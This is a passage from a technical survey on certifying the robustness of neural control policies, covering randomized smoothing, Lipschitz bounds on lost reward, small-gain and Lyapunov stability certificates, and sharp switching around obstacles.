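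Suppose the corridor robot steers hard left when it is right of the line and hard right otherwise. At 3 cm to the right, with σ = 5 cm, 72.6% of the noisy readings lead to a left turn. The formula gives a radius of 3 cm, exactly the distance to the line. In practice, the software has to estimate the probability from samples. If 726 of 1,000 samples lead to a left turn, the 99.9% confidence lower bound on the true probability is about 68%, which certifies a radius of only 2.3 cm.

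*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compared randomized smoothing with Lipschitz certificates on the same Lipschitz-bounded network, which labels every pixel of an image. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to give a tighter certificate than the Lipschitz method, and was then about 2,000 times slower per image. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tightened randomized smoothing's certificates by accounting for local Lipschitz continuity.

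The time per decision is a serious obstacle for robots. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that standard smoothing takes 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and its faster variant takes 0.7 seconds. The TOCABI humanoid would have to make 175 decisions in that time. Small control networks would run much faster than these image classifiers but still need many passes per decision.

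Smoothing certificates can also be wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1%. At TOCABI's 250 decisions per second, a rate of 0.1% would mean one false certificate every four seconds on average. In the ℓ∞ norm, the largest radius that smoothing can usefully certify also shrinks as the number of pixels grows. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite proofs that this radius can't be much above a constant multiple of 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs. For a single frame of 84 × 84 pixels, 1/√d is about 3/255.

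Kumar and colleagues' smoothed policy adds noise only once per step, so it takes hardly any extra time, and its certificate covers the total reward instead of each action. Certifying the total reward required a new proof, because an attacker can observe the effects of earlier noise and adapt. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) extended such reward certificates beyond the ℓ2 norm.

| Certificate | Work per decision | Tightness | Scope |
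|---|---|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz bound | One pass through the network | Good if training kept the bound low | Any observation, if L is known |
| Interval propagation | About two passes | Loose unless training allowed for it | One neighbourhood at a time |
| Exact local verification | Seconds or more for images | Exact | One neighbourhood, small networks |
| Randomized smoothing | Often thousands of passes | Good with enough samples | Any network, but only its smoothed version; mainly ℓ2 |

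Engineers can combine the deterministic methods, because a failed test only means that the test could not certify the state. The margin test can run at every step, and a slower local method can recheck the states that fail it. At a certified rate like SortRL's on BankHeist, about three states in every 1,000 would need the second check.

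## Certifying how much reward can be lost

A certificate for single actions leaves open what sensor errors cost over a whole run. Wu and colleagues bound this cost for policies with a known Lipschitz constant. They compare a policy's value at a state, meaning its expected discounted return from there onwards, with its value when an adversary perturbs every observation by up to ε. Over all starting states, the loss of value is at most

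α × L × ε.

The theorem was developed for behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions without using rewards, but it applies to policies trained by any method.

### From one wrong action to lost value

For a deterministic policy, the constant is

α = (1/(1 − γ)) × (L_r + γ R_max L_P/(1 − γ)).

- R_max is the largest reward in one step. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max.
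- L_r is the most that the reward can change per unit of change in the state and action.
- L_P is the most that the probabilities of the next state can change per unit of change in the state and action. Wu and colleagues measure this change in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

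A decision process with finite L_r and L_P is called Lipschitz. The proof adds up the damage from each wrong action:

1. An observation error of at most ε changes the action by at most Lε.
2. The changed action lowers the current reward by at most L_r × Lε.
3. It also changes the next state's probabilities by at most L_P × Lε. The value from the next state onwards lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), so its average falls by at most L_P × Lε × R_max/(1 − γ). Discounting by one step adds the factor γ.
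4. By a standard identity, the performance difference lemma, the total loss is the discounted sum of these one-step losses along the unperturbed run. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ).

Wu and colleagues state the theorem with the policy's local Lipschitz constant at a single state. But step 4 adds up losses at every state the robot visits, so the bound needs the largest local constant across those states. The global constant L always gives a valid bound.

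For stochastic policies, α is R_max/(1 − γ)², and L measures the change in action probabilities in total variation. This version does not use L_r or L_P because it assumes that a different action can lose all future reward.

### What the bound is worth

Suppose L, L_r, L_P and R_max are all 1 and ε is 0.01.

| γ | α | Bound on the loss | Bound without double counting | Largest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
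| 0.9 | 100 | 1 | 0.92 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 910 | 1,000 |

With these constants, the loss is at most a fraction Lε/(1 − γ) of the largest possible return. At γ = 0.9, a policy whose clean return reaches that maximum is certain to keep nine tenths of it. At γ = 0.99, the bound is vacuous because it allows the loss of the entire return. Guaranteeing a loss of at most a tenth of the maximum at γ = 0.99 requires Lε ≤ 0.001.

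Part of the excess comes from double counting, because Step 3 counts the loss of all future reward at every step, even if an earlier error has already caused that loss. The perturbed and unperturbed runs can be matched so that they reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − p, where p = L_P × Lε. Counting the loss only when the runs first separate replaces the outer factor 1/(1 − γ) in α with 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). The fourth column shows the result, which never exceeds the largest possible return in this example. However, a guarantee that allows a loss of up to half is still of little use.

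### Why deterministic simulators break the assumption

In a deterministic simulator, two different actions usually lead to two different next states. The next-state distributions then do not overlap, so their total variation distance is 1 however close the states are. If changing the action by 0.001 moves the robot by a tenth of a millimetre, L_P must be at least 1,000, and smaller action changes require larger values. No finite L_P exists, so the theorem does not apply.

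In *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022) make this objection to total variation for both policies and dynamics. Wu and colleagues accept it for policies and so treat deterministic policies separately, but they keep total variation for the dynamics.

Random disturbances make L_P finite, but it can still be very large. Suppose the corridor robot's reward is 1 − y², the corridor extends 1 m to each side of the line, and γ = 0.99. The largest possible return is then 100. The proof compares two actions in the same state, so L_P only needs to measure sensitivity to the action. If each movement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, L_P is about 4 per unit of action. With the gentle policy and a sensor error of 5 cm, Lε is 0.1 and the theorem's bound on the loss is almost 4,000. More precise movements,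 with a standard deviation of 1 mm, raise the bound to almost 40,000.

Without movement errors, a robot that starts on the line stays within 5 cm of it, and its actual loss is at most 0.23 out of a return of 100.

### Measuring how far the next state moves

The Wasserstein distance suits deterministic dynamics better. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If both next states are certain, it equals the distance between them.

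Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, used this distance to limit how quickly value can change. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Over a single step, Q has a Lipschitz constant of L_r. Each additional step multiplies the previous constant by γL_P(1 + L) and adds L_r, because a displacement affects the next state both directly and through the policy's response. If γL_P(1 + L) is below 1, the constants converge to

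L_Q = L_r/(1 − γL_P(1 + L)).

The loss of value is then at most L_Q × Lε/(1 − γ). The proof has to apply the performance difference lemma in the other direction, using the unperturbed policy's values along the perturbed run. This is because an adversary can choose errors that change abruptly from one state to the next, so the perturbed policy and its Q may not have finite Lipschitz constants.

At γ = 0.99 and L_P = 1, the condition requires L to be below about 0.01. Maran and colleagues call the condition "very demanding" because it requires heavy discounting, dynamics that pull all states together on their own, or a policy that hardly reacts to the state. Rachelson and Lagoudakis point out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Q may still be Lipschitz when it fails.

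Using separate constants for the state and the action helps somewhat. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses the condition γ(L_s + L × L_a) < 1, where L_s and L_a are the next state's sensitivity to the current state and to the action. The corridor robot has L_s = 1 and L_a = 0.1, so L can rise to 0.1, but the gentle policy's constant is still twenty times that limit.

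Both conditions add the policy's response to the displacement, although the robot steers back towards the line. Within 50 cm of the line, the gentle policy actually shrinks the distance between two runs to 0.8 of its previous value at each step. The reward changes by at most 1 per metre there, so a displacement of x metres costs at most

x × (1 + 0.99 × 0.8 + (0.99 × 0.8)² + …) = 4.8x.

A command error of 0.1 moves the robot by 1 cm, so it reduces the reward by at most 0.048. The total discounted loss over the whole run is at most 4.8.

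| Method for the gentle policy, ε = 5 cm, γ = 0.99 | Bound on the loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Total variation, exact movements | None |
| Total variation, 1 cm movement error | Almost 4,000 |
| Wasserstein, one constant for state and action | None: L would have to be below 0.01 |
| Wasserstein, separate constants | None: L would have to be below 0.1 |
| Measured shrinkage of 0.8 per step | 4.8 |
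| Actual worst loss from the line | 0.23 |

### When value itself has no Lipschitz constant

In some systems, no better calculation can make the Wasserstein bound finite. Maran and colleagues describe a system with a single possible action, so its policy has L = 0. The state s lies between −1 and 1, each step multiplies it by 1.15 up to those limits, and the reward is s. At γ = 0.75, the value function's steepest slope is 7.27, exactly the value the formula gives. At γ = 0.9, the slope at s = 0 is infinite, because a small displacement grows faster than discounting shrinks its effect on the return.

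They adapted this example to prove that, for any constant C, there is a Lipschitz system with two Lipschitz policies whose returns differ by at least C times the average distance between their actions. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang and Blanchet, 2026) gives another example, in which the state doubles at each step until it reaches 1. For one choice of discount factor and reward, the value of state x is √x. Moving from 0 to 0.0001 then changes the value by 0.01, a slope of 100, and smaller movements from 0 give steeper slopes. According to Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021), Q also fails to be Lipschitz in many typical tasks.

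A weaker guarantee survives. Maran and colleagues prove that in any bounded Lipschitz system with a Lipschitz policy, the change in Q is at most a constant times the distance raised to a power β, for any β below both 1 and

−ln γ/ln(L_P(1 + L)).

The loss is then at most proportional to (Lε)^β. At γ = 0.99 with L_P = L = 1, β must stay below 0.0145, so halving the sensor error lowers the bound by only 1%. Halving the bound would require an error about 6 × 10²⁰ times smaller. Maran and colleagues also prove that the exponent can't be improved in general.

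Adding random noise to the actions avoids these conditions altogether. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, two slightly different intended actions produce largely overlapping distributions. For rewards between 0 and R_max, the loss relative to the same noisy policy with accurate observations is at most about

0.4 × R_max × Lε/(σ(1 − γ)²),

whatever the dynamics. (The formula that Wu and colleagues print for such policies is invalid. It assumes that total variation never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but for two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0.1 apart, the values are 0.04 and 0.005.)

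The noise may not reduce return much. Maran and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on each of three simulated tasks, and in at least seven of the nine combinations, even noise nearly as large as half the action range caused no significant drop in return. But the bound still contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², and for the gentle corridor policy with σ = 0.1 it is again about 4,000.

### Imitation with a target constant

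To train policies with a chosen L, Wu and colleagues give each layer a learned number c and replace its weight matrix W with

W × ln(1 + eᶜ)/‖W‖_∞.

Here ‖W‖_∞ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, so the new matrix has a norm of exactly ln(1 + eᶜ). The product of these norms over all layers is a certified upper bound on the network's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant. Training adds a penalty of 0.001 times the amount by which the product exceeds the target. There is no penalty below the target, so the network is not pushed towards a constant policy. The product can still end up above the target, so a certificate has to use the final product rather than the target. They call the result LipsNet, but unlike the LipsNet of Song and colleagues, it doesn't divide by its own gradient.

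They recorded 100 expert runs on each of four simulated tasks: the walkers Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. They then trained imitators four times with each method and tested them under random noise and two learned attacks. One attack is designed to change the action as much as possible, and the other to lower the predicted return. Each table cell gives the average return without perturbation, then the average under the most damaging of these perturbations.

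| Task | ε | Target L | Ordinary imitator | Lipschitz imitator | SR²L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.03 | 50 | 3,340 / 889 | 3,330 / 1,094 | 3,182 / 873 |
| Walker2d | 0.03 | 30 | 4,378 / 1,394 | 4,370 / 2,268 | 4,418 / 1,379 |
| Humanoid | 0.03 | 5 | 5,399 / 2,348 | 5,313 / 3,548 | 5,449 / 2,430 |
| CartPole | 0.10 | 10 | 483 / 186 | 473 / 207 | 440 / 177 |

The Lipschitz imitators kept more of their return on every task, with a large gain on Walker2d and Humanoid and a small one on CartPole. Their clean return was at most 2% lower. Returns varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of about 1,600 on Walker2d under attack. A high target left the policy as fragile as the ordinary imitator, and a very low one reduced the clean return.

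All these returns were measured under particular attacks, and the paper does not compute a certified loss for any policy. The theorem could not provide one for the three walkers because their simulators are deterministic. Even with L_P and the other constants generously set to 1 and γ to 0.99, the Humanoid target would allow a loss of 10,000 × 5 × 0.03 = 1,500 out of a possible 100.

CartPole is the exception, because its policy draws actions at random and the version of the theorem for random policies does not require L_P. Wu and colleagues multiply the change in the network's scores by m²/2, where m is the number of actions, to bound the change in action probabilities. A factor of ½ is enough for any number of actions. Even with this smaller factor, if the policy meets its target of L = 10, an error of 0.10 could change the probabilities by 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the theorem's bound on the discounted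 loss is then 5,000, although the largest possible discounted return is 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, ε would have to be 0.0002, which is 500 times smaller than the errors in the test.

### Newer bounds on the return

Several recent bounds keep the same basic structure. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* multiplies a bound on the network's sensitivity by ε and a constant of order 1/(1 − γ)². It proves that setting individual weights to zero never raises this bound, and concludes that pruning never makes a policy less robust. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the true Lipschitz constant can rise while the bound falls. For example, a layer with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of 1.41, and the paper's formula gives 2. Setting the −1 to zero raises the norm to 1.62 but lowers the formula's result to 1.73.

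Its constant for policies with discrete random actions is also too small. If two equal scores change by 0.1 in opposite directions, the first action's probability rises by 5 percentage points, from 50% to 55%, but the formula allows a rise of only 3.5 points. The factor should be about 0.35 instead of 0.25.

Bounds that follow the two runs step by step depend on the length of the task. *CMR* limits the loss over H steps to a multiple of Lε × H × L_f^H, where L_f is the sensitivity of the dynamics. For L_f = 1.1 and 100 steps, the last factor is about 13,800. The derivation also omits the policy's response to the displacement. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) compares a policy that treats a noisy observation as the true state with the best policy for noisy observations. The loss grows in proportion to the size of the error, but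 the constant of proportionality again depends on a Lipschitz constant for the value function.

Methods based on randomized smoothing, such as those by Mu and colleagues and in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), instead use sampled noisy runs to estimate a lower bound on the return.

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) gives a more useful bound. The paper replaces the largest change in the policy over all states with the average change over the states that the unperturbed policy visits, so a few fragile states no longer determine the whole bound. It also corrects the constant in the original 2020 result by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. For rewards between −R_max and R_max, the constant should be 2R_max/(1 − γ)², which is 20,000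 instead of 19,802 at γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1.

They also derive a version whose constant depends on how much a single action can change the value, rather than on R_max. This version can be tighter in tasks where the policy recovers easily from mistakes, but looser where one mistake loses a lot of reward.

The average is especially useful for policies that pick from a list of actions. At a certified state, the perturbed policy takes the same action as before, so the change is 0. At any other state, it is at most 1. The average change is therefore at most the share of uncertified decisions, and for rewards between 0 and R_max,

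loss of return ≤ R_max/(1 − γ)² × (share of uncertified decisions).

This holds even for deterministic dynamics, and it turns the certified action rates of Nie and colleagues into limits on lost reward. If R_max is 1 and γ is 0.99, SortRL's rate of 99.69% on BankHeist limits the loss to 31 out of a possible 100, and its rate of 99.98% on RoadRunner limits it to 2. At this discount factor, the bound is vacuous once 1% of the decisions are uncertified. These figures weight all decisions equally, while the theorem gives early decisions more weight. They also treat the published rates as exact, but the rates come from a sample of runs, so a real certificate would need a confidence margin.

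## Certifying that the controlled system stays stable

The bounds on lost reward were so large mainly because they ignored the direction in which a policy pushes the system. With a model of how the system moves, engineers can account for that direction and prove that the system is stable. This means that it returns towards its target after a disturbance and, while sensor errors continue, its distance from the target stays within some multiple of their size.

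### When a smaller constant makes things worse

Some systems drift away from their target on their own, like a pendulum balanced upright. Suppose the distance x from the target grows by 20% per step, and the policy subtracts k times the measured distance:

x′ = 1.2x − k(x + e)

Here x′ is the next value of x, and e is a sensor error of size at most ε. The policy's Lipschitz constant L is k. Each step multiplies the old distance by |1.2 − k| and adds at most kε. If |1.2 − k| is below 1, the added errors form a geometric series, and in the long run

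|x| ≤ kε / (1 − |1.2 − k|).

This limit is 3ε for k = 0.3, 1.2ε for k = 1.2 and 10ε for k = 2. At k = 0.3 the policy is only slightly stronger than the drift, so the effects of old errors fade slowly. At k = 2 it overshoots the target at every step. A constant error drives the system to 3ε when k = 0.3, and an error that alternates in sign drives it to 10ε when k = 2, so both of these limits are tight.

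No k of 0.2 or less stabilizes the system, and neither does any nonlinear policy that outputs zero at the target and has L of 0.2 or less. Such a policy's command at x has magnitude at most 0.2|x|, so the next state is at least 1.2|x| − 0.2|x| = |x| from the target, no closer than before.

Whether a smaller Lipschitz constant is safer depends on how the system behaves without control. The table gives the long-run limit on |x| for three systems, in multiples of ε.

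| k | Settles by itself (0.8x) | Stays where it is (1.0x) | Drifts away (1.2x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 1 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | No limit | No limit | 10 |

The corridor robot belongs in the middle column, with k = 0.1 × L. Reducing its L from 2 to 1 would not reduce its long-run error. Lowering L makes a system steadily safer only if the system settles by itself.

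### The small-gain condition

For systems that settle on their own, a Lipschitz bound alone can prove stability. The proof uses the system's gain, which is the largest possible ratio of output size to input size. A signal's size is the square root of the sum of its squared values over the whole run. For x′ = 0.8x + u, where u is the policy's command, the gain is 5, because a constant command of 1 eventually holds x at 5.

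Let g be the system's gain, and suppose the policy outputs zero at the target. Its own gain is then at most L. If the run starts at the target, the sizes satisfy

‖x‖ ≤ g‖u‖ ≤ gL(‖x‖ + ‖e‖),

so if gL is below 1,

‖x‖ ≤ gL‖e‖ / (1 − gL).

The requirement gL < 1 is the small-gain condition. The only detail of the dynamics it uses is g, but it has to guarantee stability even for policies that push away from the target. With g = 5 it requires L < 0.2, and at L = 0.2 a policy that pushes away from the target cancels the system's natural settling. But with a policy that always pushes back, u = −kx, the system is stable up to k = 1.8, nine times the limit.

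The condition can't be used for the other two columns of the table. A steady push moves the corridor robot farther and farther, so its gain is infinite. Any system that drifts away on its own also has infinite gain.

Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*, built the small-gain condition into training. They rescaled each weight matrix to a chosen spectral norm instead of 1, so the product of these norms bounds L. They tested this on a linear model of NASA's scaled-down passenger jet, in which the policy moves the elevator. The model's gain is 30.8, so L must stay below 0.0325. They set the norm of each of the three matrices to 0.31, which keeps L at or below 0.0298.

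This guarantees stability but leaves the policy very little control over the aircraft. A speed error of 1 m/s can move the elevator by at most 1.7°, and the policy performed clearly worse than one trained without the constraint. The guarantee against sensor errors is also modest, because with gL at 0.92 the formula allows the aircraft's deviation to reach 11 times the error.

The small-gain condition is more useful when a network only corrects a controller that already works. In *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation*, Zhou, Pereida and colleagues (2021) use a network to adjust the commands sent to a stable robot so that the robot responds like a simple reference model. The network keeps learning during operation, but its layers fix L whatever the weights are, so the small-gain proof holds throughout. In a simulation with a gain of at most 1.12, they set L to 0.89,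 and the system remained stable at every learning rate they tried, while an ordinary network destabilized it at high rates.

They then used the method on a small commercial quadrotor that had to balance a pendulum. They estimated the quadrotor's gain at 0.68 from its response to sine-wave commands. Other commands might produce a larger response, so they set L to 0.8 instead of the permitted 1.47. The proof then holds as long as the true gain is below 1.25. With the network, the quadrotor balanced the pendulum while hovering, with a typical position error of 8 cm. Without it, the system was unstable. However, the small-gain proof covers only the quadrotor's response to commands, not the outer loop, where a separate controller balanced the pendulum.

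### Copying an expert that is already stable

Another way to use the direction of the policy's response is to imitate an expert whose actions are known to push the system in the right direction. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) trains a policy to match the expert's recorded actions as closely as possible while keeping the policy's Lipschitz constant below a chosen L.

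Suppose the expert shrinks the distance to the target to at most ρ times its previous value at every step. The learned policy differs from the expert by at most η when both see the true state, and a sensor error adds at most Lε. If a change of 1 in the action moves the next state by at most b, then

next distance ≤ ρ × (current distance) + b(Lε + η).

A system that starts within distance r of the target therefore stays there if

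b(Lε + η) ≤ (1 − ρ)r,

and its long-run distance is at most b(Lε + η)/(1 − ρ). With η = 0, this reproduces the limits for the drifting system above.

The formula also shows why L can't be too small. In the drifting system, an expert with k = 1.2 reaches the target in one step, so ρ = 0. A linear copy with a smaller constant L differs from the expert by up to η = (1.2 − L)r. Since b = 1, the condition becomes Lε ≤ (L − 0.2)r, which fails for any L of 0.2 or less when there are sensor errors.

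The Lipschitz constants also bound η between the recorded states. If every state lies within a distance s of a recorded one, the learned action changes by at most Ls over that distance and the expert's by at most L*s, where L* is the expert's Lipschitz constant. The two actions then differ by at most (L + L*)s plus the largest error at the recorded states. Training needs no model of the system, but checking the stability condition requires b and ρ.

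Al Makdah and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that follows a path. The expert was a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard optimal controller for linear systems, with a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. When the learned policy's constant was limited to L = 1, it matched the expert exactly. With L = 0.1, it tracked the path poorly, but sensor errors of up to 0.5 hardly changed its performance. The results were similar for a wheeled robot whose expert had a constant of 16.65. A policy limited to 0.5 took a different route to the target but was hardly affected by position errors of up to 0.7.

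They conclude that better performance without sensor errors can only come at the expense of robustness. This fits these two systems, neither of which drifts away from its target without control, but it is not true in general. For the drifting system, raising k from 0.3 to 1.2 both speeds up recovery and cuts the long-run error from 3ε to 1.2ε.

The stability theorem doesn't cover the vehicle in the experiment, because it requires the distance to the target state, which combines position and velocity, to shrink at every step. If the vehicle is at rest 1 m from its target, a command first changes its velocity, and in the model its position changes only one step later. No controller can therefore shrink the combined distance in that first step.

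### Lyapunov functions and quadratic constraints

The usual remedy is to replace distance with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and smaller after every step. For the vehicle, with position p and velocity v, one candidate is

V = p² + pv + v².

When the vehicle is at rest 1 m from the target, V is 1. If the controller accelerates it to 0.016 m/s towards the target, V falls to 0.984, because the term pv lowers V when the vehicle moves towards the target.

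To prove that V falls under a neural network policy, engineers can reuse the idea behind LipSDP. Each neuron's output h lies between α and β times its input z, so

(βz − h)(h − αz) ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic constraint. An integral quadratic constraint has to hold only for the sum over time, so it can also describe components with memory, such as delays. Takase and colleagues use the simpler kind, in a test they take from Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020). The test looks for a quadratic V and one non-negative weight tᵢ per neuron such that

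V(next state) − V(current state) + 2 × (sum of tᵢ(βᵢzᵢ − hᵢ)(hᵢ − αᵢzᵢ)) < 0

for every state other than the target and every set of neuron outputs. As in LipSDP, the added sum is never negative in the real network, so V must fall, and the search is a semidefinite program. The small-gain condition knows only how strongly the policy can respond, whereas this test uses the actual weights and therefore the direction of the response.

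For an unstable system, the result usually has to be local. Consider a policy with a single tanh neuron:

x′ = 1.2x − 1.2 tanh(x)

Over all inputs, the ratio tanh(x)/x can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The test fails over this range because a ratio of 0 would leave the drift uncorrected. If |x| is at most 5, the ratio is at least 0.2, and each step reduces |x| by at least 4%. The test then proves that every run starting within 5 of the target reaches it. The region of attraction, which is the set of starting states that lead to the target, extends to almost exactly 6, where the command saturates and can no longer overcome the drift.

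This test lets Takase and colleagues drop the strict limit on L. They normalize only the hidden layers, leave the output layer unconstrained, and run the test after training. For the aircraft, the output layer's norm grew to 24, so the bound on L was about 800 times the value used in the small-gain experiment. The policy performed almost as well as one trained with ordinary PPO, and the test certified a larger region of attraction for it than for the PPO policy.

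They also trained policies to balance a pendulum, for which the small-gain condition is useless. Gravity's torque on the pendulum grows by 0.735 N·m per radian of tilt, so a policy whose corrective torque grows more slowly than this at the upright position can't hold it up. The table shows how training distributed the norms.

| Norm of each hidden layer | Norm of output layer | Product bound on L |
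|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.84 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 1.88 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.12 | 2.5 |
| Not normalized (3.42 and 4.20) | 1.17 | 16.8 |

Of the three normalized policies, the one with the smallest hidden norms had the largest proven region, although its bound on L was almost the same as for norms of 1.0. The improvement came from keeping the neurons' inputs small, where tanh is almost a straight line and α is close to 1. Policies with smaller norms learned more slowly, but their final motions were similar.

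These regions apply to a linear model with accurate observations. The experiments start the pendulum at 180°, where the linear model has a gravity torque of 2.3 N·m and a real pendulum has none. A certificate for the real pendulum would have to account for this difference.

### Bounding the certificate instead of the policy

For nonlinear systems, a quadratic V may certify stability only in a small region, so researchers also train a second network to serve as V. Several recent methods limit that network's Lipschitz constant, L_V, which bounds how much V changes with the state. Limiting L_V does not limit L, which bounds how much the action changes.

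Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, use it to tolerate disturbances of the true state. Their certificate is at most 1 at every starting state, at least 1.2 in the unsafe region, and falls by at least d per step until the system reaches its goal. The system therefore can't enter the unsafe region. It must also reach the goal eventually, because V has a lower limit and can't fall forever. If a disturbance shifts the next state by up to δ, V rises by at most L_V × δ, so it still falls as long as

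δ < d/L_V.

Only the ratio matters. Dividing V by ten divides both d and L_V by ten and leaves the tolerated disturbance unchanged.

Training penalizes the product of the certificate's spectral norms when it exceeds a target. The verification program Marabou then finds the largest disturbance that the finished certificate provably tolerates. The table gives the size of this disturbance in the ℓ∞ norm.

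| Training of the certificate | Pendulum | Docking in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 0.0094 |
| Adversarial examples | 0.0078 | 0.0131 |
| Lipschitz target (3 for the pendulum, 1 for docking) | 0.0084 | 0.0172 |

The Lipschitz formula alone would have certified a much smaller disturbance than the verifier did. For the pendulum, d is 0.005, and converting the target of 3 to the ℓ∞ norm gives L_V = 4.2, so the formula allows a disturbance of only 0.0012, a seventh of what the verifier proved. The final numbers come from the verifier, though the Lipschitz target made the certificate easier to prove robust.

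In simulated attacks of size 0.05 on the docking task, the Lipschitz-trained system succeeded in 83% of runs, compared with 34% for ordinary training and 17% for adversarial training. On the pendulum, with attacks of size 0.01, adversarial training succeeded in 89% of runs and Lipschitz training in 70%. Random disturbances of size 0.05 caused no failures for any method on either task, so they would not have revealed these differences.

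Wang and colleagues leave observation errors to future work. Covering them also requires the policy's Lipschitz constant L. A sensor error of size ε moves the next state by at most bLε, so the certificate covers the error if bLε is at most δ, the shift it tolerates. For the corridor robot, with b = 0.1 and L = 2, a certificate that tolerates a 1 cm shift of the true position also tolerates a 5 cm sensor error. Doubling L would halve the tolerated sensor error, however small L_V is.

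*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (July 2026) trains the policy and the certificate together, each with its own Lipschitz bound. The certificate's bound, L_V, is easy to lower by rescaling, and the paper sets it to 1 for five of its six simulated systems. The policies' bounds range from 3 to 84, because each must be at least as large as the gain of an LQR controller for the same system. The pendulum's policy, for example, needs a slope of more than 9.8 N·m per radian just to counter gravity, and its bound is 38. The proofs cover disturbances of the motion, such as wind or friction. For sensor noise, the paper instead suggests filtering the measurements.

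The resulting certificates cover far more states than those from simpler methods. For the pendulum, the region that the system provably never leaves fills 72% to 75% of the state space, compared with 23% for LQR. For a cart balancing a pole, it fills about 5%, compared with 0.2%.

Lipschitz bounds also help check a certificate between sampled points, and there the constants of the policy and the certificate both matter even when the sensors are perfect. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems*, check on a grid that V falls on average in a system with random disturbances. If every state lies within τ of a grid point, V has to fall there by more than

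τ × L_V × (L_f(L + 1) + 1),

where L_f is the sensitivity of the dynamics. The final 1 accounts for the change in V at the current state, and the rest for the change at the next state. With L_V = L_f = 1, raising L from 2 to 20 increases the factor after τ from 4 to 22. The grid then has to be 5.5 times finer, which means about 30 times as many points in two dimensions.

Their training penalizes large Lipschitz constants in both the policy and certificate networks, but a good starting policy mattered more. They first trained the policy with PPO for 20 to 50 iterations, with ten runs at each of four settings. Training the policy and certificate together then succeeded in only three more of the 40 runs than training the certificate alone. Without PPO training, neither approach produced a proof.

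The number of points grows quickly with the number of state variables. The 2026 paper on robust Lyapunov functions needs fewer points because it bounds the certificate's curvature as well as its slope, and subdivides only the regions where the check is still inconclusive. On a graphics card, proving that V falls took 0.7 seconds for the pendulum (two state variables), about 8 minutes for a simplified quadrotor (six), and 9.5 hours for a robot arm (eight).

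## Safety boundaries where the action must switch sharply

When a vehicle has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, its steering must jump from one side to the other at some position, and a policy with a finite Lipschitz constant cannot jump. But many sharp switches in trained policies are not required by the task, and smoothing them causes almost no loss of performance.

### A switch the pendulum can do without

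Barbara and colleagues trained two policies to balance a pendulum, one unconstrained and one built from Sandwich layers with a Lipschitz bound of 4. The unconstrained policy switched its torque abruptly and failed under a delay of 0.1 seconds or an optimized perturbation of size 0.11. The bounded policy kept the pendulum upright under the same delay, and the same perturbation caused only minor oscillations. Its return was −157, compared with −153 for the unconstrained policy.

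Barbara and colleagues used a stronger attack than the usual kind, which maximizes the change in the action. Because the pendulum simulator is differentiable, they could search over windows of 50 time steps for sequences of errors that lowered the return itself. If the Lipschitz bound of 4 applies directly to the torque, an error of 0.11 can change the torque by at most 4 × 0.11 = 0.44 N·m, about a fifth of the range from −1 to 1 N·m.

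Across ten random initializations per setting, robustness improved steadily as the bound became smaller, up to a point. At L = 3, which was close to the best setting, the policies controlled the pendulum worse, while all the other settings reached about the same return. Barbara and colleagues suggest that the optimal policy is so far from smooth that a network with L = 3 may be unable to approximate it well. Such a low bound may also leave too little gain to hold the pendulum upright.

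Smoothing works for the pendulum because an intermediate torque does little harm. The pendulum may lose some time, but it can swing back for another attempt. In front of an obstacle, however, an intermediate action can cause a crash.

### Left or right around an obstacle

Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* illustrates the problem with a dog that wants to reach a cat behind an obstacle. From some positions the dog runs left and from others it runs right, so somewhere its decision has to change abruptly. The same problem arises for a vehicle driving towards an obstacle at constant speed. If its steering command changes continuously from left to right across the road, the command is zero at some position in between, and there the vehicle drives straight on.

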